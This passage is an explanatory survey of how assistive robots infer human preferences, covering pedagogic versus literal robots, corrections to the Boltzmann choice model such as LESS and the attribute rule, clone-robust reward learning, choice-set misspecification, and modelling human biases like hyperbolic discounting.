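The argument for pedagogic robots starts with people's incentives. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes the person and the robot as two players who receive the same reward, although only the person knows the reward function. Researchers now often call this an assistance game. The person gains when the robot understands them, so they have a reason to give up a little reward now to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting like an expert working alone is, in general, not the best way to teach the robot, even if the robot expects the person to act that way.

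In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Only the person knows θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52. A literal person makes two paperclips, since these are worth slightly more. A literal robot that initially considered every θ equally likely learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips. The total value is 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. A teacher makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips. The robot concludes that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, and the total value rises to 51.

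But a literal robot is enough in this example. A literal person makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, so a literal robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, just as a pedagogic robot would. The example shows why people should teach and why designers should expect them to, but it gives no reason to build a pedagogic robot.

A pedagogic robot does better than a literal one in a cooking task from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017). The robot initially believes that the person wants salad, but she wants soup. At one point she waits, although adding spinach would have helped make a salad. A literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it learns little from the pause and makes the wrong meal. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and concludes that she wants soup.

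The researchers also simulated a version with four recipes and measured how often the pair cooked the right one.

| Simulated person | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but they depend on the person being fairly reliable, and the robot always had the right model of the simulated person. The comparison doesn't include a robot that expects teaching from a literal person, or one that expects literal behaviour from a person who is teaching, and these are the cases that worried Milli and Dragan.

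Fisac, Gates and colleagues mention another way for the person and the robot to misunderstand each other. A person with a blue button and a red one could press blue to ask for a blue object, or the pair could use the opposite code. Either code works if both follow it, and the theory alone doesn't determine which one they will choose. A pedagogic robot can therefore be right that the person is teaching and still draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

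Pedagogic reasoning also takes more computation. In the original formulation, the robot had to consider every rule by which a person might match actions to goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by working out the person's best reply to each of the robot's plans. With four possible human actions and ten recipes, this cuts the computation by a factor of about a million. The method also allows for people who choose with Boltzmann noise. In the larger games it made solvable, the simulated person deliberately took worse actions because they signalled the goal more clearly, and the robot learned faster.

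Evidence from human observers gives some support to the assumption of teaching. In their 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the demonstrations from the coloured grid to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told some participants that the demonstrator was teaching, whether or not this was true. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times higher when the demonstrator had been teaching, but only 1.14 times higher when the observer believed they were watching a lesson. The researchers found no significant sign that the benefit of expecting a lesson depended on whether the demonstrator was teaching, so wrongly expecting a lesson may mislead people less easily than it misled Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot.

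The most recent argument for pedagogic robots concerns control. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask whether a person can always get a robot to do what they want ("corrigible" means open to correction). In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. One block already stands on top of another, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

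Suppose the person wants the wide shape but the robot's initial belief in it is only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have done the same half the time, so a literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 0.33. The robot then puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. No first move gets the person the wide shape, even if the robot assumes the person is more rational.

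A pedagogic robot avoids this problem. Someone who wants the tall shape and thinks about how a literal robot will react has a reason to start on top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to put another one beside it. The pedagogic robot assumes people reason this way, so it can treat a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible teamwork if every goal has its own signalling action and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. In such games the reasoning takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal, which removes much of the older objection about speed. However, the proof assumes a perfectly rational person. If the person in the block example expects a fairly noisy literal robot (β = 1) and their own β is 10, their block at the side raises a pedagogic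 robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.95. If their own β is 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and the robot still builds the tall shape.

The pedagogic robot can also give the wrong shape to a literal person who wants the tall one. The next table gives the share of people who would get the shape they wanted if they were perfectly rational and 20% of them wanted the wide one.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
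|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

The order matches Milli and Dragan's theorem, with a tie in the middle. On average, the pedagogic robot does better here if more than half of the people teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives them more control, even when its model of them is wrong. This example supports their claim, because someone who wants the tall shape and gets the wide one from the pedagogic robot can learn to start on top next time, whereas someone who wants the wide shape can do nothing to get it from the literal robot. The benefit depends on people working out how the robot interprets their actions, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculation, without human participants.

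## Correcting the simple model for similar options

The literal and pedagogic robots in Milli and Dragan's comparison both use the Boltzmann formula, so they share a weakness in how it counts options. Suppose a person can walk round an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. The Boltzmann model gives each way a probability of one half. If the robot then adds two more right-hand paths to its list, each a few centimetres from the first, the model gives each of the four paths one quarter. The predicted chance of going left drops from 50% to 25%, although nothing about the person has changed. Adjusting β does not help, because the four paths have the same reward and so get the same probability at every β.

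*LESS is More*, by Bobu and colleagues, is the main attempt in robotics to correct this problem. It argues that the Boltzmann model needs a structural correction because the model was designed for separate options, while a robot deals with a continuous range of movements. The corrected model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), keeps the exponential but divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories surround it. This added measure makes LESS slightly richer than the Boltzmann model, though LESS does not model biases or limited planning.

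### The duplicates problem

The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out the difficulty in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Economists usually illustrate it with red and blue buses, but Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, notes that Debreu's own options were a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Adding the second Beethoven performance should mostly take listeners from the first, but Luce's axiom requires the quartet to lose the same proportion of its listeners as the first Beethoven performance does.

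*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a similar example. A traveller offered one bus and one train takes the bus 60% of the time. If there are instead three buses that differ only in colour, and the traveller doesn't care about colour, the train should keep its 40% share and each bus should get 20%. Under Luce's rule, each bus is still 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the train, so the train's share falls to 2 in 11, or about 18%.

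Their solution, the attribute rule, describes a choice in two steps. The person picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", with a probability proportional to its value. They then pick among the options that have this attribute. Write w(x) for the value of attribute x, and s(x, o) for how strongly option o has it. The probability of choosing o is

P(o) = Σ [w(x) ÷ Σ w(x′)] × [s(x, o) ÷ Σ s(x, o′)]

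where the outer sum runs over the attributes of o, the first inner sum over all attributes on offer, and the second over all options. With a value of 3 for "bus" and 2 for "train", each of three buses gets 3/5 × 1/3, or 20%.

The rule also handles options that partly overlap. Suppose a traveller likes two cities equally. One airline flies to both cities, and two other airlines fly to only one each, a different city for each airline. The traveller picks a city and then an airline that goes there, so they choose the airline that serves both cities half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

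Gul and colleagues prove that, if the options are varied enough, the attribute rule is the only one that meets two conditions: adding a duplicate does not affect the odds among unrelated options, and Luce's kind of consistency still holds between options that have nothing in common. They also prove that every attribute rule describes someone who picks the option with the highest utility, where the utilities vary at random from one occasion to the next. A modeller can therefore solve the duplicates problem without giving up the idea that people choose what they value most. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Luce's rule is the only model with randomly varying utilities that keeps the odds between two options fixed.

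Gul and colleagues warn that attributes are subjective, and an observer such as a robot has to infer them from the person's choices. Someone who cares about colour will not treat a red bus and a yellow bus as duplicates, however alike they are in other ways.

### From buses to trajectories

Bobu and colleagues turn the attribute rule into a model of movement as follows:

1. They treat the full set of a trajectory's feature values, φ(ξ), as its only attribute, and use the exponential of its reward as the attribute's value. Trajectories with identical features then count as one option and share its probability equally.
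2. Exact matching is too strict for continuous movement, because two paths a millimetre apart would count as unrelated. They replace it with a similarity, s(ξ, ξ′), which is highest when the features are identical and falls gradually as they differ.
3. They add up the similarity of ξ to every trajectory the person could have taken, including ξ itself. The total, D(ξ), measures how densely other trajectories crowd around ξ.
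4. They divide each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by this density.

For a finite list of trajectories, the result is

P(ξ | θ) = [exp(β R(ξ)) ÷ D(ξ)] ÷ Σ [exp(β R(ξ′)) ÷ D(ξ′)]

In the obstacle example, the left path has a density of 1 and the three right-hand paths each have a density of about 3. LESS gives the left path a probability of one half and each right-hand path a probability of one sixth.

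This is the formula that Ortega and Braun derived by assuming that thinking takes effort, with starting probabilities proportional to 1 ÷ D(ξ). LESS therefore starts with each kind of trajectory, rather than each individual trajectory, about equally likely.

To measure similarity, Bobu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of the distance between two sets of features:

s(ξ, ξ′) = [1 ÷ (σ√(2π))] × exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² ÷ 2σ²)

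The constant σ is the bandwidth, which sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Similarity falls to 61% of its maximum at a distance of σ, 14% at 2σ and 1% at 3σ. If σ is very small, each trajectory is similar only to itself, so all the densities are equal and LESS gives the same results as the Boltzmann model, except when there are exact duplicates. A very large σ has the same effect because all trajectories are then equally similar to each other, so the correction matters only at intermediate values of σ.

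Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically by sampling some trajectories and taking the σ that maximises Σ log D(ξ), which amounts to finding the smooth density that best fits the sample. The formula as printed includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so a working version has to leave that term out or set a minimum for σ. Because σ comes only from the trajectories, the robot doesn't need human data to set it, but people may not group trajectories in the same way.

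Transport researchers have used a similar correction since 1999. In a path size logit model, each stretch of road has a factor that shrinks as more routes share it, and a route's weight is multiplied by the average of these factors over its length. Three routes that share all their roads get a factor of one third each, as in LESS. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses this model because many of the routes available to its riders share streets.

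*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes a known flaw in path size logit. Routes too long for anyone to take still count as overlapping with sensible routes, which makes the sensible routes look less distinctive. One repair is to give longer routes less influence. LESS is less prone to this flaw because it compares trajectories by the features that determine reward, so trajectories that count as similar usually have similar rewards.

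### Left or right

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether LESS predicts people's choices better. They recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a short path to a goal on a small grid while avoiding an obstacle in the middle. A control group chose between mirror-image paths on the left and right. A second group could also choose from two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns. The control group also saw a path through the obstacle as an attention check, and the researchers excluded three people who failed it.

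The control group was there to measure how much people liked each side for reasons of their own. In that group, 47.5% went left, so the left path had a weight of 0.475 ÷ 0.525, or 0.90, relative to a right-hand path. With three right-hand paths, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 3), or 23%, will go left. LESS treats the three as one option and again predicts 47.5%. In the second group, 15 of 37 people (41%) went left.

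| | Boltzmann | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share going left | 23% | 47.5% |
| Chi-square (observed share 41%) | 6.27 (p < 0.05) | 0.72 (p = 0.4) |
| Smallest bound for equivalence | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The chi-square statistic measures how far the observed counts are from the predicted ones. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so the test rejects the Boltzmann prediction but not the LESS prediction. But many predictions would pass with a sample this small. LESS would have passed if anywhere between 12 and 23 of the 37 people (32% to 62%) had gone left. The Boltzmann prediction also came fairly close to passing, and would have passed if two of the 15 people who went left had gone right.

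The equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The starting assumption is that the real proportions differ from the prediction by more than some bound, and the test checks whether the data rule this out. Bobu and colleagues had no natural bound to use, so they reported the smallest one that the data support. For a choice between left and right, the bound of 0.22 for LESS means the true share going left is within about 16 percentage points of the prediction. The bound of 0.39 for the Boltzmann model corresponds to about 28 points. LESS is closer, but 16 points is still a wide margin.

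The two models' bounds were also closer when the researchers counted the four paths separately, at 0.29 for LESS and 0.36 for the Boltzmann model. This was because people favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicts. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people cared about something else, such as distance from the obstacle.

Both predictions also depend on the control group, which had only 40 people. If the true share going left there was 60%, which is within the margin of error, the Boltzmann model would predict 33% for the second group, which is compatible with the 15 people who went left. The study also did not test the kernel or the bandwidth, since the researchers set the density of the right-hand paths to exactly 3. A density of about 2.3, meaning that people saw the three paths as similar but not identical, would have fitted the 41% exactly. The study is reasonable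 evidence that people group similar paths, but it provides little evidence about how they judge similarity.

### Learning too little and too much

The way a robot counts similar options also affects what it learns. Suppose that in the coffee mug example β is 1 and the rewards under hypothesis A (protect the laptop) and hypothesis B (be quick) are the same as before. The long way round now crosses open floor, so there are ten nearly identical long routes, while the one short route passes between two desks. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each hypothesis.

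| What the person does | Boltzmann robot | LESS robot |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one of the long routes | 0.55 in A | 0.73 in A |
| Takes the short route | 0.86 in B | 0.73 in B |

The Boltzmann robot predicts that even a person in a hurry has a 79% chance of taking one of the ten long routes, simply because there are so many. It therefore treats a long trip as weak evidence of concern for the laptop and a short trip as strong evidence of hurry. Bobu and colleagues describe this as under-learning from demonstrations in dense regions and over-learning from those in sparse ones. The LESS robot learns equally from both trips.

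The Boltzmann robot's conclusions are correct, and the LESS robot's are not, if people really do pick among ten separate long routes. Bobu and colleagues tested both robots in a simulated grid with two objects, where a robot had to learn whether to stay close to or away from each object. Eight reward functions and 150 random seeds gave 1,200 sets of demonstrations from simulated people who followed LESS and another 1,200 from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model. Each robot interpreted both collections. On average, the robot whose model matched the simulated people gave more probability to the true θ and more often rated it the most likely (p < 0.001 in each case).

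This is expected from probability theory when a robot has the right model, so the simulation does not favour LESS over the Boltzmann model. It shows that the choice between them matters for inference, but the case for LESS still depends on the online study of 37 people.

The average result also did not hold for every reward function. For one, the Boltzmann robot did better even when the simulated people followed LESS. The true preference was to stay away from both objects. Most of the demonstrations did so and lay in a sparse region, but two passed closer to the lower object and lay in a denser region. The Boltzmann robot gave those two almost no weight and inferred the correct preference. The LESS robot gave them more weight and split its belief between avoiding both objects and avoiding only the upper one. Bobu and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann robot was lucky, because it would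 have confidently inferred the wrong preference if the two atypical demonstrations had been in the sparse region.

LESS also depends on having the right features. In another simulation, the simulated people judged similarity partly by a path's average position, which did not affect the reward and which the robot did not know about. The LESS robot still did better than the Boltzmann robot on their demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues caution that this advantage may simply reflect that the simulated people followed LESS. If an unknown feature makes every option look distinct to the person, someone who follows LESS will behave just as the Boltzmann model predicts.

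### Steadier conclusions on a robot arm

A real robot arm has far too many possible trajectories to list, so the robot works with a sample. The sample may contain many trajectories of one kind by chance, and a Boltzmann robot will treat the surplus as real alternatives. Bobu and colleagues expected LESS to be less sensitive to this. In three tasks, the 12 people who guided the robot arm kept a mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. For each demonstration, the researchers drew ten samples of alternatives at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the robot's ten resulting beliefs about θ differed.

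On the laptop task, LESS gave significantly steadier beliefs with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories (p < 0.001 for each), but there was no detectable difference at 300 and 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. On the task of keeping the mug away from the body, the two models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations for this task were more ambiguous.

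LESS partly corrects for an uneven sample of trajectories, which may explain its advantage on the laptop task as much as its model of human psychology does. A robot with time to draw 1,000 trajectories needs this correction less. But many robots have to decide quickly from a small sample, and for them a correction that takes little computation is useful regardless of how well it models people.

When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations to learn what the average person wanted, the Boltzmann model gave steadier results than the corrected model on the laptop task when samples were small. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the Boltzmann model's tendency to over-learn. At least one of the 12 demonstrations is likely to fall in a sparse region, and it largely determines what the robot infers, whichever sample the robot draws. The robot's belief is then consistent because it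 depends on very few people. The researchers had no true θ against which to check either model's accuracy, so they did not rule out that the Boltzmann model is better when there are many varied demonstrations.

### When near-copies should count

A person may prefer a strategy because there are many good ways to carry it out. For example, someone steering a robot with an awkward joystick may choose the open side of a room, where a small slip does no harm, over the narrow side, which has only one good path. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) builds this idea into a robot that infers a person's plan from a few demonstrations. It models the person as choosing a strategy and then a way of carrying it out, each with Boltzmann noise. It scores a strategy by all the ways of carrying it out, not only the best one, so strategies a person can execute reliably become more probable.

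LESS would cancel much of this effect. People in the online study only picked a path from a picture, so they had no reason to prefer a side with room for error, and the study cannot show what people do when they have to steer. Discounting near-copies may be right only when a person chooses a path without having to worry about following it.

Near-copies also cause trouble when developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The standard method fits one set of Boltzmann rewards to everyone's comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of one answer can noticeably change the rewards learned this way, however close the copy is.

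The cause differs from the one in robotics, because each choice involves only two answers and a third cannot draw choices away from either. The distortion appears when one reward function summarises the preferences of people who disagree. The standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average against the other answers in the data. Suppose art beats romance in 60% of comparisons, romance beats food in 90%, and art beats food in 65%. Romance then wins 65% on average and art 62.5%. If someone adds a near-copy of the romance answer, romance ties with its copy, so its average falls to 60%, while art's falls only to 61.7%. Art now ranks first, although nobody's opinion has changed.

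Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. An answer in a crowded region therefore gets a small weight, as a trajectory in a dense region does in LESS. They prove that this makes the learned rewards robust to near-copies, and illustrate it with descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated annotators with different tastes. Adding near-copies changed the favoured topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the rewards when the answers were weighted. They make no claim about how often near-copies have this effect in real training data.

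*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) objects that these weights can jump, and that two similar answers can get very different weights. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three answers sit at corners of a square. When a near-copy of one is added, the original's weight drops from 0.375 to 0.025, while the copy gets 0.395. The smooth kernel in LESS avoids such jumps but requires choosing a bandwidth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proposes robustness to near-copies as a natural first benchmark for learning rewards from comparisons.

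### When the robot is wrong about the options

LESS corrects how a robot counts the alternatives on its list, but the list may be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive pack, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, similarly warns that people who seem to prefer staying at home may have childcare duties or no transport they can use.

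The size of the mistake depends on both what the robot's list of options leaves out and what it wrongly includes. Suppose three routes pass a laptop at different distances. Under hypothesis A, the far route has reward 1, the middle route 0.5 and the near route 0. Under hypothesis B, these rewards are reversed. The person wants to protect the laptop, but a locked door blocks the far route, so they take the middle one. The robot uses a β of 3 and starts by giving A a probability of 0.5.

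| Routes on the robot's list | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|
| Middle and near (correct) | 0.82 |
| Far, middle and near | 0.50 |
| Middle only | 0.50 |
| Far and middle | 0.18 |

If the robot includes the blocked route in its list of options, it learns nothing from the person's choice. If it also leaves out the near route, which the person rejected, the middle route becomes the worst option on the list for someone who cares about the laptop, so the robot wrongly becomes less confident that the person cares about it.

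Freedman and colleagues found the same danger in simulations on four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best available demonstration, and the robot interpreted it using the wrong list. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right list, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row of the table covers 24 simulated cases.

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Mistake in the robot's list | Average regret |
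|---|---|---|
| Yes | Options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In those cases the person had only bad options and picked the least bad. The robot's list contained nothing worse than that choice, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long trips through lava.

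The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are exact opposites because of a result that Freedman and colleagues prove. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration whichever of two lists was theirs. Then whatever the robot loses by using the first list when the second is correct, it gains by using the second when the first is correct. If both situations are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The losses and gains don't cancel for a designer who always makes the same mistake.

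Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to give the robot a long list of options, because a long list is less likely to omit something the person rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, advise the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to move a robot arm holding a cup of coffee and spills some despite their best efforts. If the robot assumes that the person could have moved the arm in any way, it may conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

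Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes that the person always picks the best available option. If the robot's list of options contains only things the person could do, including what they did, the robot never rules out the true reward function. In the worst case, the list contains only the demonstration and the robot learns nothing. If the list includes things the person could not do, the robot may rule out the true reward function and become certain of a false one.

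They also prove that leaving options off the robot's list never makes it overconfident, whereas in the simulations by Freedman and colleagues missing options tended to make it overconfident. The proof assumes that the person never errs. With Boltzmann noise, a list that is too short can make the robot overconfident. In the example of the ten long routes, a robot that listed only one of them would have a belief of 0.73 in A after a long trip, compared with 0.55 for a robot that listed all ten.

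The robot still needs alternatives to learn from. Waiting for the person to reveal them is slow, because people seldom demonstrate their worst options. If someone with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance that they will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives by altering the person's own demonstration. They add small random errors, remove some of the joystick commands, or hold the commands steadier. The robot assumes that the person could have produced these simpler movements and chose to do better.

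Ten students tested the method on three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The robot recovered the intended weights more accurately than one that assumed people could do anything, and its movements had lower regret. These tasks suited a method that assumes people are doing their best with poor controls. A capable person who tilts the cup on purpose would give the same demonstration, and the robot would wrongly learn to hold the cup upright.

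## The case for modelling specific biases

LESS and better lists of options correct the robot's assumptions about what a person was choosing between. They don't help when a person considers the right options and keeps making the same mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A robot could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues argue that the human model should include the cause of such a mistake, such as a false belief or a temptation, instead of treating the mistake as noise.

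### False beliefs and temptation

A model of false beliefs can prevent an error that an adjustable β only delays. In the coffee mug example, someone who wants to be quick but has never noticed the short route takes the long one, and a Boltzmann robot soon infers that they want to protect the laptop (hypothesis A). Now suppose the robot allows for some chance that the person doesn't know about the short route and would take the long one whatever they wanted. The table shows its belief in A, with β at 3 and a starting belief of 0.5.

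| Assumed chance that the person doesn't know the short route | Belief in A after one long trip | Belief in A after five long trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Further trips no longer make the robot certain that the person prefers the long route, because someone who has never noticed the short route would also keep taking the long one. The robot can find out which is true by pointing out the short route. Its guess about how often people overlook routes affects the result, but any of the guesses above zero avoids false certainty.

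Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting to represent temptation. A person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient they are. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then change their mind when the 30th day comes. This can't happen with the discount factor γ, because each extra day of delay shrinks every reward by the same proportion. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), this exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

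Suppose k is 1, and a walker values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. At the start, the café is eight steps away and a doughnut shop on the way is six steps away. The meal's discounted value is 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11 and the doughnut's is 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86, so the walker sets out for the café. When the walker is one step from the doughnut shop, the café is three steps away. The doughnut is now worth 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the meal 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so the walker stops for a doughnut.

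A walker whom Evans and colleagues call naive doesn't foresee the temptation of the doughnut shop and stops there on the way to the café. A sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In their example, another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to the start, so someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there, and someone who simply wanted the café would have kept walking. A Boltzmann robot therefore has to attribute the naive walker's route to noise. A robot that models temptation can infer that the walker values the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

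Evans and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula for choosing actions but also inferred the person's beliefs, impatience and self-knowledge. They gave their program three trips by the same walker, two ending with a doughnut and one reaching the café by the longer route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

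The researchers then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The stated margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this doesn't establish that most people would agree with the program. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that a walker liked the café, then rated explanations for the naive or the sophisticated route. They rated yielding to temptation and avoiding it highest. Another 71 people, who hadn't seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most likely kinds of explanation were the same as theirs.

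These experiments suggest that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but they can't show that its interpretations are right, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

### Changing one part of a planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan avoided this problem in *Human irrationality* by simulating people and choosing their reward functions. They began with the Bellman update, the rule that a planner applies repeatedly to find Q-values, written here for V(s), the highest Q available in state s:

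V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum averages over the possible next states s′, weighting each by its probability P(s′ | s, a). Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing one part of the update at a time.

| Part of the update | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions |
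| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales, so that an n above 1 makes likely outcomes seem more certain |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales, so that a positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Treats a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size as −c log(1 + r) |
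| Sum of present and future | Extremal bias | Replaces r + γV(s′) with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′), and so cares about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Short sight | Uses a smaller γ, or stops after h updates and so looks only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Divides r + V(s′) by 1 + kV(s′) |

They tested these people on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. Every action led at random to one of two next states. Three of the states gave a reward when the person left them. Each of these rewards could be one of four sizes, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions. The robot knew the type and strength of the person's bias. It watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

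The researchers scored the robot by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the robot gave to the true reward function. A robot that is certain of the true reward function scores 0, and one that gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores ln 64, or 4.16.

With enough data, the robot learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias except the prospect bias. After 30 steps, it learned most from an optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by someone with n = 0.1 and a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10.

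The result holds only for some settings. Many others made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. An n of 0.1 describes someone who thinks all possible outcomes are almost equally likely, which is closer to the opposite of an illusion of control. Ordinary Boltzmann noise also led to better inference than perfect rationality did, so the finding does not by itself favour a richer human model over the Boltzmann model. It does remove one argument against richer models, that biased behaviour contains too little information to be worth decoding.

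### Why a short-sighted driver reveals more

A perfectly rational person may behave the same way under many different reward functions. In an example from a proof by Chan and colleagues, a person chooses between an option worth a positive amount θ and an option worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 100. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so a robot that knows β can work out θ from how often the person chooses the worthless option.

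Planning only a few steps ahead had a similar effect in a driving simulation. Each simulated driver wanted to keep up speed while moving into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars were travelling. The drivers differed only in the weight they put on speed (0.5, 1, 2 or 4). They planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step and planned again. The robot knew how many steps ahead they planned.

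| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

A robot that learned nothing would score ln 4, or 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers, because they merged between the two cars however much they cared about speed. Drivers who looked three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

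If the robot could only separate two of the weights from the other two, it would score ln 2, or 0.693. If it could only separate one weight from the other three, it would score ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. The results for three and five steps are very close to these values, so the robot apparently learned only which of two groups the driver belonged to.

Chan and colleagues also tried a common method that returns a single best estimate of the weights. They scored how closely the estimate's direction matched that of the true weights, with 1 meaning an exact match. The score was 0.999 for drivers who looked three steps ahead, 0.940 for five and 0.350 for seven. The researchers started each search at the true weights to avoid poor local solutions, which makes the high scores less impressive and the low score more striking.

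One suggestion is that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This would be a form of teaching and, like other forms, would need testing on real people.

### What it costs to ignore a bias

Whether the robot accounted for a bias made much more difference than which bias it was. When the robot assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, its log loss could be worse than if it had kept its starting beliefs. This can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A robot that gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one that considers all 64 candidates equally likely.

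Another of their simulations, a grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, shows how such mistakes arise. A person who looks only four steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is farther away than that. The Boltzmann robot assumes the person has considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

A defender of the Boltzmann model can fairly object that Chan and colleagues did not fit β to each kind of person. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, fitting β removed much of the harm from one combination of biases, but regret was still about twice that of the correct model. Fitting β did not help with overoptimism.

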